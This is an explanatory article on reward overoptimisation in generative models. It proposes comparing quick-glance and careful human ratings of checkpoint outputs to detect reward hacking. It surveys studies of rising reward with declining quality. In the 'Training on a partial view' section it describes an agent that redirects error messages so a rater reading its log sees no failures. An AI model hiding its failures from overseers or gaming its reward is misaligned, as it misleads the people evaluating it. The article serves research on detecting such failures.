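# Comparing casual and careful ratings of the same generated outputs to detect reward overoptimisation

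## Reward overoptimisation and the idea of two viewing conditions

Reward overoptimisation is a failure in the training of generative models, which are programs that produce images, video, audio or text. Developers often finish training such a program by adjusting it to score well on a reward model, a second program that predicts how people would rate an output. At first the outputs improve as the score rises, but if training goes on too long, the score keeps rising while the outputs get worse. *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* (2024) examined the problem under this name in image generators and warned that it can arise even when the reward model was trained on a lot of human preference data. Many later authors call it "reward hacking" instead. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, use that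 term when reward scores go up but people judge the images to be worse.

Their definition relies on people to notice the decline, and what people notice depends on how they view a picture. A picture of a violinist with warm light and a fused left hand may be rated highly as a thumbnail on a phone and poorly on a desktop monitor. If reward training produces more and more pictures of this kind, ratings from a quick look and ratings from a long one should diverge as training proceeds. Measuring that divergence is a possible test for overoptimisation.

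### From votes to a trained generator

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides this kind of training into three steps. People evaluate some outputs, a reward model learns to imitate their evaluations, and a training algorithm adjusts the generator towards outputs that the reward model scores highly.

For images, the human judgement is usually a choice between pictures generated from the same prompt. An early reward model, *Human Preference Score* (2023), was trained on choices that 2,659 users of a channel on the chat service Discord made while generating pictures for themselves. For *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) assembled 1.17 million comparisons, some from annotators who had passed a qualifying test and others from users of the commercial generator Midjourney, who had picked a favourite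 among four candidates. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used about 5 million votes from Arena, a website where visitors compare the outputs of competing models without knowing which model made which.

The reward model gives each image a single number *r*. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers image 1 to image 2 is

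P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

When two images have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of winning a vote. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring image's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Developers adjust the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded votes as closely as possible. Some teams collect marks for single images instead. Annotators marked images from 1 to 5 for the production model that Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe in the *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*. The reward model learned to predict the probability of each mark, and the reward is the average mark weighted by those probabilities.

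Training then adjusts the generator to raise this score. In the scheme that Xu and colleagues use, the generator produces a group of images for one prompt and the reward model scores them all. Each image's "advantage" is its score minus the group's mean score, divided by the group's standard deviation. The algorithm makes images with a positive advantage more likely in future and the others less likely, and repeats this for thousands of prompts. People cannot do the scoring themselves because there are too many images. In the main runs by Ban and colleagues, the generator produced 1,152 images at each of 150 steps, about 173,000 in all. Developers save copies of the generator, called checkpoints, during training, so a researcher can later see what the outputs looked like after 30 steps, or 60, or 150.

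### Why the score is a proxy

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for something hard to measure. The reward model's score is a proxy for human ratings, which are themselves a proxy for the quality of the image, and either proxy can be inaccurate.

The reward model can mispredict the ratings, and it becomes more likely to do so as the generator is trained. Developers normally freeze the reward model before this training starts. As *HPSv3++* (2026) points out, the generator's outputs then move away from the images the reward model learned from, and the scores lose their calibration.

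Ratings can also misjudge quality. According to *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026), voters rank images with attractive faces higher, reward models pick up the same bias, and generators trained on those rewards produce more attractive and less varied faces. This is an example of superficial appeal, meaning qualities that raise first-impression ratings whether or not the output holds up under inspection. People asked to rank images by fidelity showed less of the bias than people asked to rank them by aesthetic preference.

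A reward model can fail to penalise artifacts, the defects that a generator leaves in its output. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) collected 202 pairs of images in which only one image had a visible structural flaw. HPS, a reward model from the same family as HPSv3, scored the clean image higher in 108 of the pairs, barely better than chance. The result doesn't show why. Perhaps the voters overlooked such flaws, or perhaps they noticed them but the reward model didn't learn to penalise them.

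Errors of this sort do limited harm while the reward model merely ranks images that already exist. Training is different because it searches for high scores, and so it concentrates the outputs wherever the score is too generous. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, worked out what this implies for the early part of the curve, using ratings of text. Let *d* measure how far optimisation has moved the distribution of outputs from where it began (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and let Q(d) be the average human rating at that distance. For small *d*,

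Q(d) ≈ Q(0) + A√d + Bd.

The coefficient A grows with the correlation between proxy and human rating. B depends on the quality of outputs near the extremes of the proxy score, with a correction for the score's skew. If A is positive and B is negative, the gains begin to flatten. Two reward models can therefore agree with people equally well on average and still lead to different results under training. The formula holds only near the start of training and does not predict an eventual fall.

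When Ban and colleagues trained the image generator FLUX.2-dev on a preference reward alone, the reward kept rising while actual quality soon levelled off and then declined. They used an AI judge to measure the quality of the checkpoints. Choi and colleagues instead measured quality as the mean rating from people whose scores were not used in the proxy. With either kind of judge, the curve can show a decline only if the judge can detect it.

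### How an ordinary human study can miss the decline

Developers who want to know whether a rising score reflects better images usually run a blind comparison. In *Z-Reward* (2026), for instance, annotators rated the trained generator's image as better than, about the same as, or worse than the baseline's. This check will catch a generator that has collapsed into noise or garish colour.

A second study of human preferences may not catch overoptimisation if people view the pictures under the same conditions as the original voters. Suppose the original voters looked at each pair of pictures on their phones for a few seconds, chose warm light and did not notice hands. The reward model learned to reward warm light and ignore hands, and training against it gave the generator better light and worse hands. If the developer now hires a second group to compare pictures in the same way, they choose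 the warm light too. The study has measured the same quantity that the reward model was meant to predict, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that the pictures improved.

Casper and colleagues describe a well-known case of this from robotics. Researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, using the judgements of people who watched flat renderings of the scene. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, where it only seemed to be grasping. More viewers at the same angle would presumably have approved too. Casper and colleagues add that limits on "time, attention, or care" can have the same effect as a bad camera angle, because the rater does not take in information that is on the screen.

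Some raters look at outputs very briefly. In *Finding the Subjective Truth*, Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen (2024) describe how their company, Rapidata, gathers votes through mobile apps. A session holds up to three comparisons, and sessions on preference or coherence lasted 12.5 seconds on average. A full session of that length allows about four seconds per pair, including the time to tap an answer. The company imposes a five-second penalty on people who answer faster than a set minimum. Some of Rapidata's votes are used for reward models. *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (2026) drew on 15,000 of its video preferences, though the published timings are for images.

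People may spend little time looking at the pictures even when they can take as long as they want. In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 30 people who compared AI images on a 24-inch monitor. The experimenters set no time limit and encouraged careful evaluation. Decisions took 11.0 seconds on average, but participants looked at the chosen image for only 2.30 seconds and the other for 2.13. Each trial also had a text prompt to read.

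Other projects make raters take longer. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of paintings with 15 expert annotators, the annotation tool blocked any answer in the first 10 seconds of a comparison, and the annotators' median times ranged from 21 to 28 seconds per pair. If a reward model were trained on such ratings, there would be less reason to expect a gap between casual and careful ratings. Whether raters were hasty has to be established separately for each dataset.

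Papers often don't report enough about how ratings were collected for a reader to tell whether people preferred the new model after a quick glance or a careful look. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) surveyed 37 papers, found human evaluation in 20 of them, and noted that details of the rating interface are often left out. *Rethinking Human Evaluation Protocol for Text-to-Video Models* (2024) covered 89 papers on video generation, found that nine described the interface, and noted that the way an interface presents the videos affects the results. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* (2026) gives more detail than most. Its interface hid the answer buttons for a short period after each image loaded, to discourage rushed responses, and logged how long people took.

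### Showing the same images twice

The remedy is to vary how raters view the images. For example, an experiment could use 100 prompts and four checkpoints: the generator before reward training, and copies from steps 50, 100 and 150. Each checkpoint produces one image per prompt, for a total of 400. One group of people sees each image for one second at thumbnail size and then rates it from 1 to 7. A second group rates the same images at full size, with no time limit.

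The thumbnail viewing is the casual condition, which limits what a rater can notice, and the full-size viewing is the careful condition, which lets the rater inspect the output. For video, the casual version might be a two-second excerpt on a phone and the careful version the whole clip with replay. For speech or music, raters might listen through a laptop's speaker in the casual condition and good headphones in the careful one.

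The casual-careful gap at a checkpoint is the mean casual rating minus the mean careful rating of the same outputs:

gap = mean casual rating − mean careful rating.

A positive gap means that the images look better at a glance than on inspection. At zero, the longer look changes nothing on average. A negative gap means that inspection helps, as it might with a crowded street scene that is illegible at thumbnail size and absorbing at full size. With invented figures, the experiment might come out like this:

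| Checkpoint | Mean casual rating | Mean careful rating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 4.6 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Step 50 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 0.3 |
| Step 100 | 5.5 | 4.8 | 0.7 |
| Step 150 | 5.7 | 4.4 | 1.3 |

Researchers who collected only casual ratings would report steady progress and recommend step 150, but the careful ratings stop improving after step 50 and lose most of their gain by the end.

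The first row shows a gap of 0.3 before any reward training. Small pictures hide blur and noise whatever their source, and raters may be generous when they have barely seen something, so ordinary photographs could well show a gap of the same size. A positive gap at one checkpoint is therefore poor evidence of overoptimisation. The change in the gap between checkpoints, called a difference in differences, is better evidence. Between the first and last rows it is 1.3 − 0.3 = 1.0. The subtraction removes any effect of thumbnails or haste that adds the same amount to the gap at every checkpoint.

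### What researchers have tested so far

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run this experiment on an image, video or audio generator. Researchers have varied how outputs are presented and compared generators before and after reward training, but they do not seem to have done both in the same study.

*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) is the closest work on presentation. It tested how well people could tell AI-generated images from real photographs, with display times varied at random from one second to no limit. People did worse than chance on 43% of the AI images when they had one second, and on 17% when they had unlimited time. Many generated images evidently contain flaws that people miss at a glance. Participants did not rate how much they liked the images, though, and the study did not follow a generator through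 reward training.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared people's judgments of text and code produced before and after reward training, using the same time limit throughout. Studies of image generators tend to use human raters at only one stage of training. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026), annotators made blind comparisons on 100 prompts and reported visible distortion or artifacts, but all the trained images came from step 2,000. Ban and colleagues used AI judges to score checkpoints from five stages of training, while the human voters on Arena saw only finished models.

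## Why training should widen the gap, and when it should not

Much of what researchers know about reward overoptimisation comes from experiments on text. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied how quality changes as optimisation against a reward model continues. Human ratings at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They used it to compare pairs of answers from a language model, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models to predict the results. They then optimised answers against a proxy and scored them with the gold model.

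They optimised in two ways. For best-of-n sampling, they generated n answers to a prompt and kept the one with the highest proxy score. For reinforcement learning, they adjusted the language model itself, much as image developers adjust a generator. In both cases the proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Let *s* be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised and the original answers, the measure of distance used in the previous section. The gain in gold score followed

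best-of-n: R(s) = s(α − βs)

reinforcement learning: R(s) = s(α − β ln s).

α sets the size of the early gains and β sets how quickly they erode. The best-of-n curve peaks at s = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at s = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

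Random error in the proxy would not produce such a peak. Suppose the proxy score equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Each extra point of proxy score then brings an expected gain in quality of

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)).

If the two variances are equal, that is half a point, which is disappointing but still a gain. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs drifting away from those the proxy was trained on, which *HPSv3++* also describes for images. For instance, a proxy may have learned from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

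The gold model in this experiment both supplied the labels and judged the results, so the curves show only what happens when a reward model mispredicts its raters. Gao and colleagues note that overoptimisation can also arise when labellers choose options that merely appear to match what they want, which their set-up does not capture. The casual-careful comparison is meant to detect this second kind.

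### What later work changed

The rise and fall has since appeared in other settings, but it no longer looks universal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts as a proxy for true quality. A simple quadratic in *s* fitted about as well, so the exact form is uncertain. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) showed that, under certain conditions, the pattern is inevitable for a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-n. According to the summary in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), their analysis also allows true reward to improve steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then recover.

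The same paper gives the example of a proxy that overrates every output by the same amount. This error is harmless because the proxy still ranks the outputs correctly, so the highest-scoring output is still the best one. By the same reasoning, a reward model that fails to penalise fused hands does no harm as long as training doesn't change the number of fused hands.

The amount of preference data also limits how far optimisation can usefully go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

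√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that the developer allows. Once K passes roughly ln M, further optimisation adds risk without raising the achievable gain. More data helps slowly. In their experiments M went from 600 to 300,000, a 500-fold increase that raises √ln M by only about 40%.

Developers can also collect new ratings during training. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, retrained the reward model in each of four rounds on the language model's latest answers. Gold scores dropped below zero in the first round when optimisation went far enough, but by the fourth round they stayed positive. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained at the end. New ratings correct a reward model that mispredicts its raters, but they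 do not help with defects that the raters overlook in every round.

Another common safeguard is to penalise distance from the starting model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this had about the same effect as stopping training early. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), the penalty can fail when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few outputs get enormously inflated scores. Limiting the reward at both ends avoids that failure.

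The two curves can separate widely. In one training run from *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), the model's rating from its own reward model rose from 1808.3 to 1971.5 between steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating fell from 802.8 to 501.5. The paper does not call this a decline in human-judged quality because no people judged the outputs. For images, *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports that subjective quality under its method peaked at around 200 epochs of training.

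### Training on a partial view

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied what happens when raters see only part of what they are rating. In their main example, an AI agent installs software and the rater reads only a log. The agent can keep error messages out of the log by redirecting them. If the rater takes the absence of errors as a good sign, training rewards the agent for hiding failures. Such feedback pushes a system towards outputs that look good to the rater, whatever their actual value. Lang and colleagues call the amount by which an output's apparent value exceeds its actual value the overestimation error.

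The casual-careful gap is related to that quantity and can be measured, and it should be large after successful training on casual ratings. Suppose one generator makes the images that are the best possible on careful inspection, and another makes the images that are the best possible at a glance. Unless the same images are best by both standards, the second generator gets higher casual ratings and lower careful ratings than the first, so its gap must be larger.

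Lang and colleagues prove that a system optimised for appearance must differ from the truly best one in at least one of two ways. In "deceptive inflation", the system looks better and raters overestimate it more. In "overjustification", it makes the result worse for the user in order to make its good work visible, like an agent that prints long logs the user would rather not read. An image generator might do something similar by enlarging and centring every subject, which makes thumbnails legible but full-size compositions dull. The gap could then rise from −1 to 0 even if none of the images had fused hands.

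This argument compares two ideal end points. A real generator starts at neither, and the argument does not imply that the gap grows from one checkpoint to the next.

### A simple model of the gap

The following model is an illustration and has not been fitted to any data. Each image has an immediate appeal *a*, which every rater registers, and hidden defects *d*, which a rater may or may not notice. In viewing condition *c*, a rater notices a share p_c of the defects and gives the rating

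a − p_c d.

The casual-careful gap is then

(a − p_casual d) − (a − p_careful d) = (p_careful − p_casual) d.

The appeal cancels out, so the gap equals the quantity of defects multiplied by the extra share of them that careful viewing reveals. If the shares revealed by casual and careful viewing stay the same throughout training, any growth in the gap comes from growth in the defects.

An important assumption here is that raters value appeal as much after a minute as after a second. If glossy lighting delights people at first and then bores them, the gap can grow without any new defects. Measurement problems can also look like a growing gap, for example when casual and careful raters use the rating scale differently.

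Suppose that casual raters notice 30% of the defects and careful raters notice 90%. Low visibility at a glance is plausible in the early stages of overoptimisation, when, according to Ba and colleagues, affected images differ only slightly from normal ones. Suppose also that the reward model deducts even less for defects than casual raters do, so that the reward is a − 0.1d. Four checkpoints might then look like this:

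| Checkpoint | Appeal *a* | Defects *d* | Reward | Casual rating | Careful rating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 4.90 | 4.70 | 4.10 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 1.5 | 5.85 | 5.55 | 4.65 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 6.20 | 5.60 | 3.80 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 5.0 | 6.40 | 5.40 | 2.40 | 3.0 |

Between the first and second checkpoints, the gap grows from 0.6 to 0.9, but the careful rating also improves, from 4.10 to 4.65. The images have more defects, yet people who inspect them still like them better. A developer who stopped training at the first sign of a widening gap would lose this improvement. In this model, a growing gap shows that hidden defects are accumulating, but it indicates overoptimisation only if the careful ratings also fall while the reward rises, as they do from the second checkpoint onwards. Lang and colleagues make a similar theoretical point, that the best available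 system can still look better than it is.

Whether a training step raises each measure depends on how many points of appeal it adds per point of new defects. Careful ratings rise only if this ratio is above 0.9, casual ratings only if it is above 0.3, and the reward only if it is above 0.1. The first step in the table has a ratio of 2.0, so all three measures rise. The second has a ratio of 0.33, so the reward and the casual rating rise but the careful rating does not. The third has a ratio of 0.2, so only the reward rises.

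A human study under casual conditions would not have detected the problem until the fourth checkpoint. By then the careful rating had fallen 2.25 points from its peak. Careful rating is most useful at the third checkpoint, when casual raters still report a slight improvement.

### Why hidden defects should accumulate

The example assumes that defects increase. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) give one reason to expect this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes, the machine's objective includes only some of them, and limited resources force a trade-off. If optimisation settles on a final state, it drives every omitted attribute to its minimum, because any resources used on that attribute could have gone to one in the objective.

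Their worked example is a system that recommends content online. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, but the objective includes only the first two. The squares of the four attributes cannot add up to more than 100. An even split gives each attribute a value of 5, for a total utility of 20. If no attribute can go below zero, fully optimising the objective gives revenue and engagement about 7.07 each and leaves nothing for the others, for a total of 14.1. When optimisation starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, total utility first rises, then levels off and falls.

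It is less obvious whether image generators face such a trade-off. Improving the lighting need not make a generator worse at drawing hands. But a more elaborate scene has more places where something can go wrong, so a reward for dramatic, crowded pictures could also increase defects. The training runs of Hong and colleagues fit this pattern, because aesthetic scores rose under the HPS reward while measures of correct composition dropped.

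A developer could test for the trade-off before training begins. Choi and colleagues give an explicit formula for the coefficient A that governs the first gains in human ratings. It is √2 times the covariance between rating and reward, divided by the standard deviation of the reward. They apply it to ratings, but the formula works equally well for the difference between two ratings of the same image. Let *g* be an image's casual rating minus its careful rating, *r* its reward and σ_r the standard deviation of the reward. Near the start of training,

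gap(s) ≈ gap(0) + √2 · Cov(g, r)/σ_r · s.

The gap therefore widens at first only if the reward model already tends to prefer images that look better than they are. In the illustrative model, this means that

Cov(a, d) > 0.1 Var(d).

For training to widen the gap, appealing images from the untrained generator must have more defects than unappealing ones, by enough to outweigh the reward model's small deduction for defects. If appeal and defects are unrelated, the gap should shrink slightly at first. To predict which will happen, a developer could have people rate a few hundred images from the untrained generator both casually and carefully, then compare the difference between each image's two ratings with its reward score. The forecast would be rough. When Choi and colleagues checked their method against actual training of a language model, the gain was about half what the idealised calculation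 predicted. Longer training can also produce new kinds of defects.

The gap might not widen at all. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the attributes the objective omits stay constant, every gain in the objective is a real gain. The reward may also penalise the defects that matter. If the reward in the example were a − 0.9d, it would equal the careful rating, and moving from the second checkpoint to the third would lower the reward.

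Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, studied a generator whose reward came from an automatic check of objects, counts, colours and positions. For prompts that asked for a position, such as one object to the left of another, people judged a single image from the trained generator correct for 92% of the prompts. They found at least one correct image among eight from the untrained generator for only 52%. An improvement like this holds up when people check the images carefully, and it may be more obvious to someone who has time to read the prompt. The gap between casual and careful ratings could well stay the same or shrink in such a case, though Bhatnagar did not compare ratings from different viewing conditions.

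### What the comparison cannot detect

The gap reveals defects only when careful raters notice more of them than casual raters do. A green cast is as obvious in a thumbnail as on a large monitor, and so is the absence of a dog that the prompt asked for. For such defects p_casual equals p_careful, so the gap stays at zero however bad the images become. This failure is fairly harmless, because both ratings fall and an ordinary human study would find the problem.

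Defects that neither group notices are a bigger problem. If both shares were zero in the example, both groups would give ratings of 5.0, 6.0, 6.5 and 6.9, and the results would look like uninterrupted progress. Giving raters more time does not always help them find such defects. Casper and colleagues cite work by Saunders and others in which people with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries. An image might similarly contain an impossible mechanism or an anatomical error that only a specialist would recognise.

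Some losses are visible only across many images. Bhatnagar notes that several studies have found that reinforcement learning makes a generator's outputs less diverse. A rater who sees one excellent portrait cannot tell, however long they study it, that the generator now draws nearly the same portrait every time. Raters would have to see many outputs side by side to detect the loss.

A third blind spot is features that people like however long they look. Suppose that training makes colours more vivid, and that this adds the same bonus *b* to every casual and careful rating. The bonus cancels out of the gap, just as appeal does, and careful ratings go up. Some experiments on viewing time suggest that lay viewers may well react to saturated colour in this way. Whether this counts as overoptimisation depends on what the developer wanted. The images improved if the aim was to please the public,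 but they got worse if the aim was natural-looking photographs. In that case, raters would need a different question, such as how realistic the colours are.

Because of these blind spots, evaluators have to look at the casual and careful ratings as well as the gap between them. The table below lists the main patterns when the reward-model score keeps rising.

| Casual ratings | Careful ratings | Gap | Reading |
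|---|---|---|---|
| Rise | Rise by more | Shrinks | Real improvement, including in details that casual raters tend to miss |
| Rise | Rise equally | Unchanged | Improvement that survives inspection, or a loss or flashy feature that inspection does not expose |
| Rise | Rise by less | Grows | Real improvement with accumulating hidden defects; a warning, not yet overoptimisation |
| Rise or stay level | Fall | Grows | Overoptimisation that an ordinary casual study would miss |
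| Fall | Fall by more | Grows | Advanced overoptimisation, now partly visible at a glance |
| Fall | Fall equally | Unchanged | Overoptimisation with obvious defects; a casual study is enough to find it |
| Fall | Rise | Shrinks | Less striking images that reward inspection; no sign of overoptimisation |

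## What reward training does to generated media

The most detailed study of what reward training does to images comes from Hong and colleagues. They trained Janus-Pro, an image generator that they used in a 1-billion-parameter and a 7-billion-parameter version, under four different rewards:

- HPS, which imitates human preferences;
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the things named in the prompt are in the picture;
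- ORM, a language model with vision, fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt;
- HPS and Grounding DINO together.

Training lasted about 3,000 steps. Along the way they tracked a range of automatic metrics and looked at the images themselves.

Training with each reward mostly improved metrics similar to that reward. Training with Grounding DINO or ORM raised scores for matching the prompt but lowered scores for aesthetic quality and human preference, while training with HPS did roughly the opposite. Three broader metrics showed no consistent upward trend under any reward.

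Reward training changed the images in obvious ways. Training on HPS produced vibrant backgrounds and striking colours, and eventually oversaturated, unreal-looking pictures. Adding Grounding DINO to the reward did not fix this. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM alone led to simple scenes built around a single object, with less variety. Under HPS the metrics began to collapse shortly after step 1,200, so the published curves for that reward stop there. Comparing casual and careful ratings would be useful in the steps before that collapse, when the pictures still look attractive.

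Structural artifacts appeared under every reward. Examples include warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, objects with overlapping outlines, and a human body merged with a bear's head. The bear's head would be obvious even in a thumbnail, but someone who looks for only a second could easily miss a slightly warped racket.

### Did training add the artifacts?

Hong and colleagues' measurements support the claim that training failed to remove these artifacts, which is weaker than their view that the generator exploits artifacts as a loophole. Scores from their artifact detector, ArtifactReward, did not rise meaningfully under any of the existing rewards, but this does not show that training added artifacts. EvalAlign, a separate automatic benchmark, rates how faithful images are to reality. Under HPS, the smaller generator's EvalAlign score fell from 0.764 to 0.757 and the larger one's from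 0.869 to 0.854. Under Grounding DINO, both scores rose slightly.

Whether training adds artifacts matters for the proposed test, because in the previous section's simple model, the gap between casual and careful ratings grows only if hidden defects increase.

Another benchmark, WISE, complicates the story further. It uses the language model GPT-4o to rate realism and aesthetic quality.

| Generator | Training | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
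|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | None | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| 1 billion parameters | HPS | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| 1 billion parameters | HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.576 | 0.547 |
| 7 billion parameters | None | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| 7 billion parameters | HPS | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| 7 billion parameters | HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.661 | 0.582 |

GPT-4o rated the smaller generator's images as more realistic after HPS training. Perhaps they were so poor before that training on human preferences improved nearly everything about them. The larger generator's images gained aesthetic quality but lost realism, which looks more like the pattern the casual-careful comparison is meant to find. But the loss of realism could be due to oversaturated colour, which raters don't need extra time to see.

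Adding ArtifactReward raised realism but lowered aesthetic quality in both generators. Hong and colleagues attribute the drop in aesthetic quality to less exaggerated colour. Whatever the cause, some of the appeal gained from HPS training was hard to keep once the reward also penalised artifacts.

### Which reward models detect a flaw

Hong and colleagues tested reward models on the 202 human-labelled pairs of clean and flawed images to find out why the rewards didn't prevent artifacts. A model got 1 point if it scored the clean image higher, half a point for a tie and 0 otherwise. Its accuracy is the average over all pairs.

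| Reward model | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

Random guessing on 202 pairs would give an accuracy of 0.50 with a standard error of about 0.035. Aesthetic Score's accuracy is more than two standard errors below that, so it tended to score the flawed image higher on these pairs. Grounding DINO and ORM mostly gave both images the same score, as expected from models that check only whether the right objects are there.

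As described in the previous section, training widens the gap at first only if appealing images tend to have more defects. The flawed images here did tend to get a higher Aesthetic Score. However, the researchers picked the pairs to contrast clean and flawed images, so this correlation may not hold across a generator's ordinary output.

ArtifactReward scores an image by the probability that a vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether the image contains unrealistic artifacts. An automatic procedure repeatedly rewrote the question to reduce mistakes on about 200 labelled images. Hong and colleagues do not say whether those images were separate from the 202 test pairs, so the 0.80 result may be too high.

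One common safeguard is to check a generator with several reward models. Ba and colleagues trained a generator using only CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, as the reward. By step 200, the CLIP score had risen 3.4% and two human-preference scores had barely moved. By step 400, the CLIP score was up 7.3%, but the preference scores were down 2.8% and 4.4%. To catch such trade-offs, they measure the share of images that beat the baseline on every reward model. Even with their own training method, which aims to improve all the rewards together, only 17% of images beat the baseline on all four reward models.

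This count reveals a flaw only if at least one of the four reward models penalises it. If none of them penalises a warped racket, for example, an image containing one can still score higher on all four.

### Sameness, noise and extra arms

Researchers saw similar failures before the recent wave of work on reward hacking. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) introduced DRaFT, which adjusts a generator by following the gradient of the reward back through the steps that produce an image. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 to raise an aesthetic score, using the names of 45 common animals as prompts. The images improved at first, then became near-copies of one high-reward image. Randomly disabling up to 95% of the reward model's units during training did not prevent this.

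Training on HPSv2, a later version of HPS, made pictures more colourful and less photographic. A generator trained on a mixture of rewards sometimes produced elaborate images when the prompt called for a simple drawing. In another experiment, Clark and colleagues rewarded images that are hard to compress. Too much of this training covered the pictures in an obvious, harsh texture and gave one octopus more than eight arms, which a viewer has to count to notice.

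The kind of damage depends on the reward. According to *Reward Guided Latent Consistency Distillation* (2024), too much training on HPSv2.1 repeats objects from the prompt and saturates the colours, while too much on PickScore, another model of human preferences, mutes them. Overtraining on CLIPScore makes the words of the prompt appear in the picture. ImageReward can introduce fine-grained noise, which would probably disappear if the image were small enough.

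Viewers notice some losses only if they read the prompt, because a beautiful picture without artifacts can still leave out something the user asked for. *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a significant drop in a text-matching score after one common training method used an aesthetic reward called VILA.

Other losses, such as reduced diversity, can be detected only by comparing many images. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) measures diversity over 64 images per prompt. It also compares training methods at equal reward levels. Reward hacking gets worse as optimisation continues, so a method could otherwise look safer only because it had trained the generator less.

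### Loss of motion in video

Video generators can lose motion while each frame still looks good. Many video rewards include a term for temporal consistency, the similarity between neighbouring frames, and the easiest way to increase it is to stop things moving.

Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CoRe*, trained the video generator Wan2.1 against a fixed reward model and measured the results automatically at three checkpoints:

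| Step | Reward | Amount of motion | Image quality | Consistency of the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.06 | 67.91 | 96.35 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.17 | 67.07 | 97.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.78 | 64.23 | 97.59 |

By step 500, motion had fallen by a fifth and image quality by only about 1%. Someone who judged the clips from still frames would have noticed little. The run also kept training on real videos to limit how far the generator changed. Without this extra training, the generated videos began to blur around step 15, developed a grid pattern by step 24 and collapsed by step 100. The training set-up can therefore strongly affect how quickly a failure becomes obvious.

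Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, studied programs that edit videos on request. They made three altered copies of each edited clip, all as long as the original. One showed only every second frame, one showed every fourth, and one was frozen on the first frame. A reward that combined appearance with temporal consistency gave its highest score to one of the altered copies in 97% of cases. When they trained an editing program on this reward, motion fell by 61% in clips that originally had real motion, while a measure of how well the clip matched the prompt improved.

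The effect was not universal. On a second generator, CogVideoX-2b, the same reward increased motion by 19%, while two other rewards reduced it by 42% and 88%.

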